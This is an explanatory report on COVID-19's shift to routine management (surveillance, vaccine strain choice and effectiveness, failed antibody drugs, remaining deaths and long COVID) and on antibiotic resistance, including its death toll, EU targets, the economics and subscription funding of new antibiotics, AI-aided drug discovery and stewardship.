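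In December 2025, WHO published a plan for managing coronaviruses until 2030 (WHO, 2025). It covers COVID-19, MERS (a deadlier coronavirus that people catch mainly from camels) and any new coronavirus. The plan advises countries to combine their coronavirus work with their programmes for influenza and other respiratory diseases, and to prepare for a new pandemic. A network of 45 national laboratories, 11 of which joined in 2025, monitors coronaviruses in people, animals and the environment.

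### What changed in practice

Governments moved to routine management at different times. Denmark lifted its restrictions in September 2021, brought some back that winter, and lifted them again in February 2022. England stopped offering free tests to most people in April 2022. Japan put COVID-19 in the same legal class as seasonal influenza on 8 May 2023. The US federal emergency ended three days later, along with the rule that insurers pay for eight home tests per person each month. *Is the COVID Pandemic Over?* (Cullinan, 2023) reported that the US also dropped its vaccine mandates for federal employees, hospital staff and international travellers that day.

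With so little testing, case counts lost most of their value. Cullinan noted just before WHO's decision that its dashboard showed no new cases in the previous 24 hours, because many countries had stopped monitoring infections. Britain had a better measure until March 2023, when its Office for National Statistics stopped swabbing a random sample of households. The survey tested people whether or not they felt ill, so it could estimate how many had the virus. In late March 2022, the estimate for England was about one person in 13.

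Wastewater monitoring partly substitutes for testing individuals. Infected people shed viral genes in their faeces, so laboratories can measure the virus in a city's sewage. The results show whether infections are rising and which variants are spreading. They do not give a reliable count of infected people, because the amount of virus each person sheds varies widely, and they do not measure how ill people are.

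Reporting also became less frequent. WHO now assesses the global risk every six months instead of every three, according to its *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment*, which rated the risk moderate at the end of 2025. Countries report COVID-19 vaccinations once a year, on the same form as other vaccinations, according to WHO's *Immunization, Vaccines and Biologicals*. In the United States, hospitals did not have to report COVID-19 admissions between May and November 2024.

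Laboratories also sequence far fewer samples, which makes new variants harder to spot. If a variant causes 1% of a country's infections, sequencing 300 random samples gives a 95% chance of finding it, but sequencing 30 gives only a 26% chance (1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* samples). The equipment and skills largely remain, however. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) reports that more than 110 countries have strengthened their genetic surveillance of pathogens in recent years, but describes this progress as fragile.

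Fewer people now qualify for vaccination. In 2021 and 2022 rich countries offered vaccines to nearly everyone, but in March 2023 WHO's advisers stopped recommending further boosters for people at low or medium risk. The US approvals now cover everyone aged 65 and over, but cover younger people only if they have a condition that puts them at high risk. The approvals therefore exclude a healthy 40-year-old who lives with a transplant patient, although a doctor may still prescribe the vaccine.

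Cost is another barrier. A US programme that gave free vaccines to uninsured adults ended in August 2024, according to ABC News' *What you need to know about updated COVID vaccines following FDA approval* (2026). Most US insurers must cover vaccines that a CDC advisory committee recommends. But Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the committee's members in 2025, and a judge suspended their replacements in 2026, so it was unclear whether all insurers would pay.

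### How influenza vaccines keep up

The system for updating COVID-19 vaccines copies one that WHO has run for influenza since 1952. National laboratories in about 130 countries collect samples from patients year-round and test more than 12 million a year. They send a selection of viruses to WHO's collaborating centres, which sequence their genes and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strain still bind to newer strains.

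The standard test uses antibodies from ferrets. A ferret that has never had influenza makes antibodies only against the strain that researchers give it, whereas most people carry a mixture from many past infections. If a ferret's antibodies against the vaccine strain bind poorly to a new strain, the virus has probably evolved away from the vaccine strain. The centres also test blood from recently vaccinated people to check whether the difference matters in practice.

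Experts meet in late February to choose influenza vaccine strains for the northern winter and in late September for the southern one. Laboratories then prepare versions that manufacturers can grow, mostly in hens' eggs, often by combining the chosen strain's surface proteins with the internal genes of a strain that grows well in eggs. Manufacturers grow, kill and purify the virus, test the vaccine and fill the syringes, while regulators check the product. The first doses arrive about six months after the meeting, and the winter peak may come four or five months after that.

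The virus keeps evolving in the meantime. In 2014, a new version of the H3N2 subtype spread widely after the February meeting had chosen an older one for the vaccine. That winter, the vaccine reduced medical visits for influenza in the United States by only about 19%, compared with 40% to 60% in a good year.

### Choosing a COVID-19 strain

WHO set up a similar advisory group for COVID-19 in 2021. *COVID-19 vaccine antigen composition, May 2026* (Haagmans, 2026), written by the group's chair, lists the main changes the group has recommended. The table compares each change with the variants that were most common in the United States the following January.

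| WHO recommendation | Strain in the vaccine | Most common the next January |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original strain plus an early Omicron variant | BQ.1.1 and XBB.1.5 |
| May 2023 | XBB.1.5 | JN.1 |
| April 2024 | JN.1 | XEC, a descendant of JN.1 |
| May 2025 | JN.1, or LP.8.1 as an alternative | XFG, another descendant of JN.1 |

The WHO group that advises on COVID-19 vaccine composition meets about every six months. The virus had changed each time, but the changes have been small since 2024. The group uses evidence similar to that for influenza, except that the animal data come from hamsters and mice instead of ferrets. Because the coronavirus spreads all year, the group cannot time its choice to a single winter season. It made LP.8.1 its first choice in December 2025, according to WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2025).

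In May 2026 XFG was the most common variant worldwide, yet the group kept LP.8.1. WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) explains that recent descendants of JN.1 differ by only about a factor of two in how well antibodies neutralize them, and that people who received the LP.8.1 vaccine made plenty of antibodies against XFG.

Twelve days later, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) preferred XFG, and the agency followed their advice, as *COVID-19 Vaccines (2026-2027 Formula) for Use in the United States* (2026) confirms. FDA's *Selection of the 2026–2027 Formula for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026) had argued that a closer match might help and noted that every manufacturer was ready to make it. The disagreement with WHO was small, since WHO had accepted XFG as an alternative.

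The FDA approved the XFG vaccines in late August, three months after its advisers' vote. mRNA COVID-19 vaccines can follow the virus more closely than most influenza vaccines because they carry only genetic instructions for the spike protein, which the manufacturer can change without growing new virus. Vaccines made from the protein itself can take longer to update. CIDRAP's *FDA vaccine advisers recommend sticking with JN.1 strain for next COVID vaccines* reports that some experts at the 2025 meeting worried that choosing too specific a strain would delay deliveries.

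By July 2026 XFG caused about 40% of US cases, although WHO had found in May that its share was falling worldwide. WHO has since begun monitoring PJ.2.1, a descendant of JN.1 that is spreading mainly in Canada and the United States. According to WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring*, antibodies from recipients of either vaccine neutralize PJ.2.1 in the laboratory.

The BA.3.2 variant, first found in South Africa in November 2024, comes from a different branch of Omicron than JN.1's descendants and has more than 70 changes in its spike protein compared with them. Current vaccines produce much weaker antibody responses to it. But BA.3.2 also binds less well to human cells, which may be why it reached about 30% of samples in some European countries without replacing other variants. So far, it has not caused more hospitalizations or deaths.

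No single strain covers both branches well. In mice with no earlier exposure, a BA.3.2 vaccine produced antibodies that worked against almost nothing except BA.3.2. In people, it produced a weaker response than the LP.8.1 vaccine. Manufacturers could put two strains in one vaccine, as they did in 2022, if BA.3.2 acquires mutations that make up for its weakness. WHO's next decision on vaccine composition is due this month, according to its *Types of data requested to inform December 2026 COVID-19 vaccine antigen composition* (2026).

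### How well the updated vaccines work

Most adults already have some immunity, so researchers now measure how much protection a new dose adds. In *Interim Estimated Effectiveness of 2025-2026 COVID-19 Vaccines in Adults*, Wiegand, Chickery and colleagues (2026) compared patients who sought care for similar symptoms and tested positive or negative for COVID-19. Among the 26,073 hospitalized patients, 6% of those who tested positive had received the new vaccine, compared with 12% of those who tested negative. After adjusting for age and other differences, the researchers estimated that vaccination cut the risk of hospitalization by 55%, with a plausible range of 41% to 66%, and cut emergency and urgent care visits by 50%.

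A Canadian study, *Interim 2025/26 LP.8.1 vaccine effectiveness estimates against COVID-19*, likewise found that the vaccine roughly halved the risk of COVID-19 serious enough for a doctor's visit. XFG caused most of those infections, so the LP.8.1 vaccine worked reasonably well against a variant it did not match.

These estimates come from the first few months after vaccination, when protection is strongest. Over a full year, the 2024–25 vaccine reduced hospitalizations by 35% in people with healthy immune systems, according to CIDRAP's *Updated COVID vaccines cut risk of hospital care, heart complications*. Its protection against emergency and urgent care visits fell from 38% in the first two months to 11% after six months. Protection against death or the need for a ventilator was higher, at an estimated 79%, according to *Estimated Effectiveness of 2024-2025 COVID-19 Vaccination Against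 Severe COVID-19*.

The benefit of vaccination to an individual depends heavily on age. In the year to September 2025, about 406 in every 100,000 Americans aged 65 and over went to hospital with COVID-19. If a dose prevents 35% of those admissions, about 700 older people need a dose to prevent one admission. The number of doses needed is many times higher among healthy young adults, who rarely go to hospital with COVID-19, and this is the main argument for narrower eligibility.

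Healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, which can make a vaccine look more effective than it is. In *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines*, Lyth, Spreco and colleagues (2026) followed 245,696 Swedes aged 65 and over. Vaccination appeared to reduce COVID-19 hospitalizations by 75% and deaths from all causes by 57%. COVID-19 caused far too few deaths to explain the drop in overall mortality, so the vaccinated group must have been healthier to begin with. When the researchers simulated a smaller difference in health between the groups, estimated effectiveness against hospitalization fell only to 69%.

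Wiegand and colleagues compared only people ill enough to seek care, which reduces this bias but cannot remove it. The CDC blocked the study from its own weekly report, where it was due to appear in March 2026, and the agency's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, then cited concerns about the method. ABC News' *What to know about COVID-19 study that was finally published* (2026) reports that a medical journal published the study in June with the same method. The result is in line with other research. Levin-Scherz's *New meta-analysis confirms effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccinations* (2026) summarizes a review of 155 recent studies in which vaccination reduced hospitalizations in adults by more than half.

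### How the antibody drugs failed

Monoclonal antibodies lost their effect much faster than the vaccines. Each is a laboratory-made copy of one antibody that binds to one site on the spike protein. Doctors gave most of them to high-risk patients soon after infection. In trials before Omicron, the combination of casirivimab and imdevimab reduced hospitalizations and deaths in such patients by about 70%. The FDA authorized six products between November 2020 and February 2022. By the end of January 2023, it had withdrawn or suspended the use of all six because of new variants.

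| Antibodies | Authorized | Use ended | Variants responsible | Months in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab | Nov 2020 | Apr 2021 | Several, including Beta and Gamma | 5 |
| Casirivimab and imdevimab | Nov 2020 | Jan 2022 | First Omicron wave | 14 |
| Bamlanivimab and etesevimab | Feb 2021 | Jan 2022 | First Omicron wave | 11 |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | Apr 2022 | Omicron BA.2 | 10 |
| Tixagevimab and cilgavimab (for prevention) | Dec 2021 | Jan 2023 | BQ.1, XBB and relatives | 14 |
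| Bebtelovimab | Feb 2022 | Nov 2022 | BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 | 10 |

Pairing two antibodies follows the same logic as combination therapy for HIV. When the Beta and Gamma variants largely escaped casirivimab, for example, the antibody paired with it, imdevimab, still worked. But Omicron escaped both antibodies in each of the two pairs then used for treatment.

The selection pressure behind these failures came mostly from ordinary immunity, not from overuse of the drugs. Too few patients received the drugs to have much influence on which variants spread around the world. Antibodies from infection and vaccination attack many of the same sites on spike as the drugs, so a variant that escaped those antibodies often escaped the drugs too, even in countries that had never used them. Saving the drugs for the patients who needed them most would therefore hardly have prolonged their usefulness, unlike with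 many antibiotics.

Treatment could still select for resistance in individual patients, and Australian researchers found resistant virus in several people within weeks of a dose of sotrovimab. Nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the pill Paxlovid, has stayed effective longer. It blocks an enzyme the virus needs to multiply, and antibodies put little pressure on that enzyme to change.

From January 2023 to March 2024, people with weakened immune systems had no authorized antibody to prevent COVID-19, and the official emergency ended during that gap. The FDA then authorized pemivibart, a new preventive antibody for these patients. To speed up the decision, it relied largely on laboratory measurements of how well the antibody neutralized current variants instead of waiting for a large trial of whether it prevented illness.

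### Who decides that an emergency is over?

WHO's director-general could end the international emergency and each government could end its own, but nobody had the authority to declare the pandemic itself over. Mike Ryan, then head of WHO's emergencies programme, said in May 2023 that the organization would never announce its end, and that pandemics mostly end when the next one begins.

The historians Erica Charters and Kristin Heitman argued in *How Epidemics End* (2021) that past epidemics rarely ended with the disease disappearing. People gradually accepted the disease as part of ordinary life, through political and social negotiation as much as through medicine. An epidemic could also end at different times for different groups, even within one society.

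David Robertson and Peter Doshi argued in *The End of the Pandemic Will Not Be Televised* (2021) that the COVID-19 pandemic would end when people stopped watching dashboards of daily cases and deaths and turned to other concerns. They found no clear measurement that marked the end of the twentieth century's influenza pandemics, and noted that deaths continued after public attention had moved on. The dashboards, they wrote, had made COVID-19 unusually visible and might prolong the sense of crisis.

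Both papers describe how epidemics have ended, but they don't show when governments should relax. People may stop paying attention because the danger has fallen, because they are tired, or because the remaining patients are easy to overlook. Shutting down a dashboard also removes some of the evidence needed to distinguish these explanations.

The case for ending emergency powers was strong by 2023. These powers let ministers close businesses and restrict movement with less scrutiny than ordinary laws receive because the measures are meant to be temporary. The measures had done serious harm, including to schooling and routine childhood vaccination, and they prevented fewer deaths once most people had immunity. A permanent emergency also makes the next alarm less effective. WHO could still declare a new emergency, and since September 2025 the amended International Health Regulations have included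 a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency.

People at high risk objected that routine management left them to protect themselves. In England in 2022, people with weakened immune systems made up about 4% of the population aged 12 and over but about a quarter of COVID-19 deaths, according to Rachael Evans and colleagues (2023). Vaccines also help them less. The 2024–25 vaccine reduced their hospitalizations by only 24%, with no measurable protection after six months. When hospitals dropped mask rules, these patients faced greater risk in places they could not avoid. People with long COVID, whose symptoms persist for months after infection, made a similar complaint because official figures focused on hospitalizations and deaths.

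These objections are mostly compatible with ending emergency powers. A government can give up the power to close shops and still pay for tests, require masks in cancer wards and count long COVID patients. In practice, many services depended on emergency rules or funding and ended when those did, often without anyone separately deciding whether the services were still worthwhile.

It is harder to settle how much continuing illness a society should accept. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, argued in 2026 that COVID-19 should no longer be treated as exceptional, because deaths and disability keep falling. The comparison with influenza supports him. The CDC estimates that COVID-19 caused 34,000 to 53,000 US deaths in the year to June 2025, which is within its preliminary range of 27,000 to 130,000 for influenza in the severe 2024–25 season. But people may tolerate influenza deaths largely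 out of habit, and COVID-19 deaths came on top of those from influenza. Measures such as better ventilation would reduce both.

### How many people still die or stay ill?

Countries had reported almost 7 million COVID-19 deaths by May 2023, but WHO put the true number at at least 20 million. The higher figure is based on excess deaths, the difference between all the deaths in a period and the number expected without the pandemic. This method works even where few people get tested, but only when there are many extra deaths. Total US deaths rose by almost a fifth in 2020, but COVID-19 now accounts for only 1% to 2% of US deaths, which is too little to separate from ordinary variation in deaths from influenza, heat and other causes.

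There is no reliable worldwide count of current COVID-19 deaths. WHO warned in 2026 of growing gaps in countries' reports of cases, hospitalizations and deaths. In the United States, the CDC estimates hospitalizations by extrapolating from a sample of hospitals and adjusting for untested patients, which produces wide ranges. It estimated 390,000 to 550,000 hospitalizations in the year to September 2025, about 100,000 more than its estimate for the year to June, although the two periods share nine months. Its estimate for the five months from October 2025 to February 2026 was 99,000 to 180,000, which suggests a decline, although the exact level is uncertain.

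WHO estimates that about 6% of infected people develop long COVID and that 15% of those still have symptoms after a year. On those figures, 100,000 infections would lead to 6,000 cases of long COVID, 900 of them lasting more than a year. However, WHO's risk assessment applies the 6% only to people who had symptoms when first infected. If half of infections cause no symptoms, the numbers would fall to 3,000 and 450.

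The percentages also closely match those in a large 2022 analysis of people infected in 2020 and 2021, before Omicron and, for many, before vaccination. The risk has probably fallen since. Yan Xie, Taeyoung Choi and Ziyad Al-Aly (2024) examined US veterans' records and found that about 10% of unvaccinated people infected early in the pandemic had lasting health problems a year later, compared with 3.5% of vaccinated people infected during the Omicron period. Veterans are older and more often male than the general population, so these rates may not apply to everyone.

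No blood test can confirm long COVID, and its common symptoms, such as fatigue and poor concentration, have many other causes. Surveys that ask people whether they have long COVID may therefore count some who are ill for another reason, while medical records miss those who never saw a doctor. It is also unclear how much each reinfection adds to the risk. If each adds even a little, the total number of long COVID cases could keep growing, because most people will catch the virus many times.

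## Why do antibiotics keep losing ground, and who pays to replace them?

Unlike COVID-19, antibiotic resistance has no clear starting date. *The Silent Pandemic* recounts that in 1940, before penicillin was on sale, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain identified an *E. coli* strain with an enzyme that destroys the drug. Doctors reported penicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in 1942, while clinical trials were still under way.

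Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave the best-known early warning about resistance when he accepted the Nobel Prize. In *Penicillin* (1945), he predicted that people would one day buy the drug in shops, take too little of it, and make their microbes resistant instead of killing them. He was right that resistance would spread, but underdosing was only part of the cause. Full courses also select for resistance, and patients have taken many of them for colds and other viral infections, which antibiotics can't treat.

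*Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) describes how British ministers consulted Fleming and other experts in 1947 about controlling penicillin sales. The experts unanimously agreed that unrestricted sale would be dangerous, and Parliament made the drug prescription-only. Within a few years, most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were still resistant to penicillin.

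For a while, resistance seemed to matter little because companies kept finding new antibiotics. Research interest in resistance fell during the 1950s, and few people heeded doctors such as Lindsey Batten, who warned in 1954 of a coming crisis, according to STAT (2016). Chemists developed methicillin, which the penicillin-destroying enzyme cannot break down. Doctors first reported methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*, or MRSA, in 1961, and it spread worldwide in the 1970s, according to *The History of Infectious Diseases and Medicine*. By then the discovery of new antibiotics had slowed, so bacteria kept evolving resistance while fewer replacement drugs were on the way.

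Farming also contributed to resistance. In 1949 researchers found by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster, and American farmers soon mixed them into feed. Britain allowed the practice in 1953. In 1969 the government-commissioned Swann report concluded that antibiotics in feed contributed to resistance and recommended a partial ban. Britain then banned several medically important drugs as growth promoters, but vets could still prescribe them. The European Union phased out antibiotic growth promoters by 2006, and the United States ended the use of medically important ones in 2017. In *Pharming animals*, Kirchhelle (2018) blames a long record of policy failures partly on short-term national goals and argues for international agreements.

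### How many people die?

Researchers count deaths from resistance in two ways. Suppose 500 people have susceptible bloodstream infections and 500 have resistant ones. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second die, there are 100 deaths in the first group and 150 in the second. The 150 are associated with resistance. But 100 of those 150 people would have died even if their infections had been susceptible, so only 50 deaths are attributable to resistance.

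*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimates that there were 4.71 million associated deaths in 2021, including 1.14 million attributable ones. Some news reports add the two figures and arrive at almost 5.9 million, which counts the 1.14 million twice. Taken together, the figures imply that resistance raises an infected patient's risk of death by about a third on average:

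4.71 / (4.71 − 1.14) = 1.32

Resistance is rarely recorded on death certificates, so the researchers estimated the totals in steps. They estimated how many deaths involved an infection, what share of those came from each type of infection, what share of those came from each bacterium, and how often that bacterium resisted each drug. Finally, they estimated how much resistance increased the risk of death. The study used 520 million records and covers 204 countries, but the data for the first step came from only 23 countries. An earlier study by the same network, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), also used models to estimate figures for places with no data. The figures for much of Africa and South Asia, where the estimated death rates are highest, are therefore among the least certain.

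The worldwide death toll rose only slightly between 1990 and 2019, then dipped during the COVID-19 pandemic. But deaths fell by more than half among children under five and rose by about 80% among people over 70, according to *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*. Children's deaths fell even as resistance to important drugs increased, because vaccines, clean water and better care reduced deaths from infections of all kinds.

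The study forecasts 39 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050, or about 1.5 million a year. Annual deaths would reach 1.91 million by 2050, with a plausible range of 1.56 to 2.26 million, and two-thirds of those who die would be 70 or older. Much of the increase comes from ageing populations. Deaths would rise by 70% from 2022 to 2050, but years of healthy life lost would rise by only 9%. The 2050 figure is much lower than the 10 million deaths a year that a British government review projected in the 2010s, which is still cited. Forecasts of this kind cannot predict a new resistance gene that spreads quickly or a very good new drug.

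### The latest resistance figures

About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to WHO (2026). The share among all infections may well be lower. Where testing is scarce, doctors tend to send samples from patients who are very ill or whose first antibiotic has failed, and those infections are more likely to be resistant.

Europe tests more consistently. In 2023 the European Union adopted five targets for 2030, with 2019 as the baseline. Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues (2026) compare the 2025 data with these targets in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030*. The 2019 infection rates in the table are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

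| Measure, 27 EU countries | 2019 | 2025 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in blood, per 100,000 people | 2.18 | 3.75 | 2.07 |
| Cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* in blood, per 100,000 people | 10.42 | 12.13 | 9.38 |
| MRSA in blood, per 100,000 people | 5.63 | 4.56 | 4.79 |
| Antibiotic use, daily doses per 1,000 people | 19.9 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| Share of use from WHO's first-choice group | 61.1% | 62.5% | 65% |

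The first row is the source of a widely reported figure, that resistant *Klebsiella* infections have risen by 72% against a target of a 5% fall. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) gives the 72% as the rise in *Klebsiella pneumoniae* infections generally, but the figure covers only bloodstream infections in the EU that resist carbapenems, powerful antibiotics that doctors keep mainly for severe cases. To reach the target, the rate would now have to fall by 45% in five years.

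Carbapenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* varies widely across WHO's European region, which includes Central Asia. At least half of samples were resistant in ten of the 43 countries with data, mostly in the south and east, while the share was below 1% in some others, according to Kommersant's *ВОЗ выразила беспокойство из-за роста заражений супербактерией в ЕС* (2026).

Giske and colleagues acknowledge that changes in how often hospitals take blood samples can affect the EU figures. But genetic sequencing also shows resistant strains spreading within hospitals, between them and across borders. More and more of these strains carry NDM, an enzyme that breaks down carbapenems and also makes many of the antibiotics Europe has recently approved ineffective. MRSA gives more reason for hope, because its rate is 19% below the 2019 level and still meets the target, although it has risen for two years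 in a row.

### Why a useful antibiotic can bankrupt its maker

An antibiotic's effectiveness is a shared resource, and each use may deplete it a little. The patient who takes a course benefits, while the harm falls mostly on future patients. Suppose a new drug will stay effective for about a million courses. If doctors prescribe it freely, including to people whom an older drug would have cured, it might last five years. If they save it for the 20,000 patients a year who have no alternative, it will last fifty. Real drugs don't have a fixed number of effective courses, and resistance sometimes declines when use falls, but the example shows why hospitals hold new antibiotics in reserve.

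Holding a new antibiotic in reserve is good medicine, but it ruins the drug's sales. At $5,000 a course, 2,000 patients a year bring in $10 million, which may not cover manufacturing, safety monitoring and the further studies that regulators require, let alone development. The company can raise the price only so much, because hospitals compare the drug with old antibiotics that cost a few dollars. A patient with high blood pressure, by contrast, may take a drug every day for decades. The company also has every reason to sell as much as it can before its patent expires.

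Achaogen, a small Californian company, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, an antibiotic that works against many carbapenem-resistant bacteria. US government contracts worth more than $100 million helped pay for the work. The FDA approved the drug in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections, but not for bloodstream infections, because the trial in those patients was too small. Sales came to less than $1 million that year. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, and an auction of its assets raised about $16 million. A few months later, WHO added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines. Cipla, an Indian company, bought most of the rights and later withdrew the application to sell the drug in Europe.

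Melinta, which had four antibiotics on the market, filed for bankruptcy in December 2019. Most large drug companies had already stopped developing antibiotics. Bankruptcy does not necessarily take a drug off the market, but investors learn from it that they may lose their money even if a drug succeeds in clinical trials.

### Subscription payments in the United Kingdom

One remedy is to pay companies to keep an antibiotic available, instead of paying for the amount used. In July 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England began paying for two drugs this way, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. Each company receives up to £10 million a year for up to ten years, however many patients take the drug. The table compares this with ordinary sales at an invented price of £8,000 a course.

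| Patients treated in a year | Income from sales | Income from subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £0.8 million | £10 million |
| 1,250 | £10 million | £10 million |
| 5,000 | £40 million | £10 million |

The company earns the same however much the drug is used, so it gains nothing by promoting it, and doctors can save the drug for the right patients without reducing that income. The NHS pays £100,000 per patient treated in a quiet year but only £2,000 in a bad outbreak. The main risk for the NHS is paying for a drug that turns out to add little.

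NICE, the agency that assesses treatments for the NHS, estimated how much healthy life the drugs would add to judge whether the payments were worthwhile. Ten years of payments for each drug come to £100 million. At £20,000 per year of healthy life, a value NICE commonly uses, each drug has to add 5,000 such years to justify the payments. NICE's committee concluded that both drugs would exceed this over the following two decades, counting the benefit of having an extra option if resistance to other drugs worsened. The committee relied heavily on expert judgement because few trials had tested the drugs in patients with the most resistant infections.

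The pilot showed that a health service can agree on such a price and keep paying it. Setting it up took about three years, so the UK-wide scheme that followed in 2024 replaced the detailed modelling with a points system. The new scheme pays between £5 million and £20 million a year per drug. It is not yet known whether subscriptions lead to new antibiotics, because both drugs in the pilot were already on sale and development takes a decade or more.

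The United Kingdom is also too small a market to change the industry by itself. Kevin Outterson, who heads the antibiotic funder CARB-X, estimated in 2021 that a new antibiotic would need roughly $3 billion worldwide over its first ten years to attract investors. The NHS was paying £100 million, about 4% of that, which is close to Britain's share of the world economy. The model works only if other rich countries pay their shares too.

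### Grants, vouchers and the PASTEUR Act

Public money for antibiotics has mostly gone into grants. CARB-X funds research up to the first human trials, and other public agencies help pay for later trials. A grant helps a small company that has no sales, and the funder can stop paying if the drug fails. But the funder bears the cost of failures, and the money usually ends around the time a drug is approved, which is when Achaogen's troubles began. A subscription pays only for drugs that succeed, but it comes years too late to pay for the first experiments, so investors must trust the government to honour its promise a decade later.

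The proposed PASTEUR Act would bring subscriptions to the United States. Under the version introduced in 2023, the government would pay a manufacturer $750 million to $3 billion per drug, over up to ten years, to supply patients in federal health programmes. The total budget was $6 billion, enough for eight drugs at the lowest price or two at the highest. Congress did not pass this version or those of 2020 and 2021.

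Some critics of the PASTEUR Act argue that it could overpay for drugs that offer patients little. Regulators usually approve an antibiotic when a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one, often in patients whose infections both drugs can treat. Such a trial is ethical and practical, but it doesn't show how many lives the new drug will save when the old one no longer works. Supporters reply that by the time enough patients have untreatable infections for a better trial, it will be too late to start developing drugs. This is a strong argument for paying early, but not for paying the same for every new drug. Both the UK scheme and the PASTEUR Act would pay more for more valuable drugs.

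In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed instead that a company with an important new antibiotic could earn a voucher for an extra year of protection from competition, which it could use for another of its drugs or sell to another company. Governments wouldn't have to fund a subscription, but health services would spend an extra year paying more for the protected drug, which might treat cancer or diabetes.

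### New drugs and AI-designed candidates

Companies are still bringing out antibiotics, some of them quite different from older ones. The table lists recent examples and the date each reached the stage shown.

| Drug | Aimed at | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Aztreonam-avibactam | Gram-negative bacteria, including many with NDM | Approved in the EU in April 2024 and the US in February 2025 |
| Gepotidacin | Bladder infections and gonorrhoea | Approved in the US in March and December 2025 |
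| Zoliflodacin | Gonorrhoea | Approved in the US in December 2025 |
| Zosurabalpin | Carbapenem-resistant *Acinetobacter* | Roche announced a final-stage trial in 2025 |
| Halicin (AI-selected) | Several species, including *Acinetobacter* | Worked in mice, 2020 |
| Abaucin (AI-selected) | *Acinetobacter* | Worked in mice, 2023 |
| NG1 and DN1 (AI-designed) | Gonorrhoea and MRSA | Worked in mice, August 2025 |

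Aztreonam-avibactam matters most for the *Klebsiella* problem. NDM cannot break down aztreonam, an antibiotic from the 1980s, but bacteria with NDM often carry other enzymes that can. Avibactam blocks most of those. Zoliflodacin is unusual because a non-profit organization, GARDP, sponsored its final trial and in return can sell the drug in most low- and middle-income countries. In that trial, zoliflodacin cured about 91% of patients, compared with 96% for the standard treatment.

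AI has so far changed the search for antibiotics more than the later stages of development. Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how well 2,335 chemicals stopped *E. coli* from growing, then trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank about 6,000 existing compounds. One of the high-ranking compounds, an abandoned diabetes drug now called halicin, killed many resistant bacteria. In 2025 another MIT team, also with Collins, used generative AI to design new molecules. It proposed more than 36 million, and the researchers made 24 of them. Seven killed bacteria selectively, and two of those, NG1 and DN1, treated infections in mice.

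AI could help a great deal with the shortage of new kinds of antibiotic. In 2025 WHO counted 90 antibacterial treatments in clinical development, down from 97 in 2023, and considered only 15 of them innovative. But a compound that cures mice must still be shown to be safe in people, and many fail. Even if AI made discovery free, the company would have to pay for human trials and then sell a drug that doctors hold in reserve. A larger supply of candidates would therefore make it more urgent to settle who pays.

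### Stewardship and national plans

Stewardship programmes try to keep existing antibiotics effective for longer. In a hospital, a specialist may have to approve certain antibiotics, or may review prescriptions after two or three days, when laboratory results show which drug the patient needs. A Cochrane evidence review by Peter Davey and colleagues (2017) found that such measures shortened treatment by about two days in randomized trials, while the death rate was about 11% with or without them. Using less of a drug does not reliably reverse resistance, but stewardship is still worthwhile because it spares patients the side effects of needless treatment.

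About 90% of human antibiotic use in Europe takes place outside hospitals, according to Europa Press' *Europa registra un aumento de infecciones sanguíneas por 'K. pneumoniae'* (2026), and simple measures can reduce it. In one English trial, the chief medical officer wrote to family doctors at high-prescribing practices to tell them that most practices in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics. Over six months, these practices prescribed about 3% less than similar practices that received no letter, a small reduction from a measure that costs almost nothing.

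WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups to guide prescribing. Access drugs, such as amoxicillin, are first choices for common infections. Watch drugs are more likely to drive resistance, and Reserve drugs are meant for infections that resist everything else. The EU wants at least 65% of antibiotic use to come from the Access group. But Giske and colleagues point out that no EU measure shows whether each prescription was appropriate. They also note that hospitals rely increasingly on Reserve and other broad-spectrum drugs, even though total consumption has fallen.

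Many governments have written plans to tackle resistance, but far fewer have carried them out. WHO reports that 173 countries had a plan in 2026, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries said their plans were both funded and fully implemented. Governments assess themselves in this survey, so the true share may be lower. Just over half have systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance. Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, reports that 72% of countries can test for resistance in the bacteria WHO selected, but only 39% can do so for the fungi. Only 36% have a national laboratory equipped for both, and the target for 2030 is 80%.

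In 2024 the UN General Assembly set a target of reducing deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.5 million. Estimated deaths in 2021 were already about halfway to the target, but that drop reflects the pandemic dip and may not last. Countries can also meet the target without reducing resistance. An associated death is any death with a resistant infection, so vaccines, clean water and clean hospitals lower the number by preventing infections. The target is sensible for saving lives but is a poor measure of whether antibiotics are remaining effective.

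### Too little access and too much use

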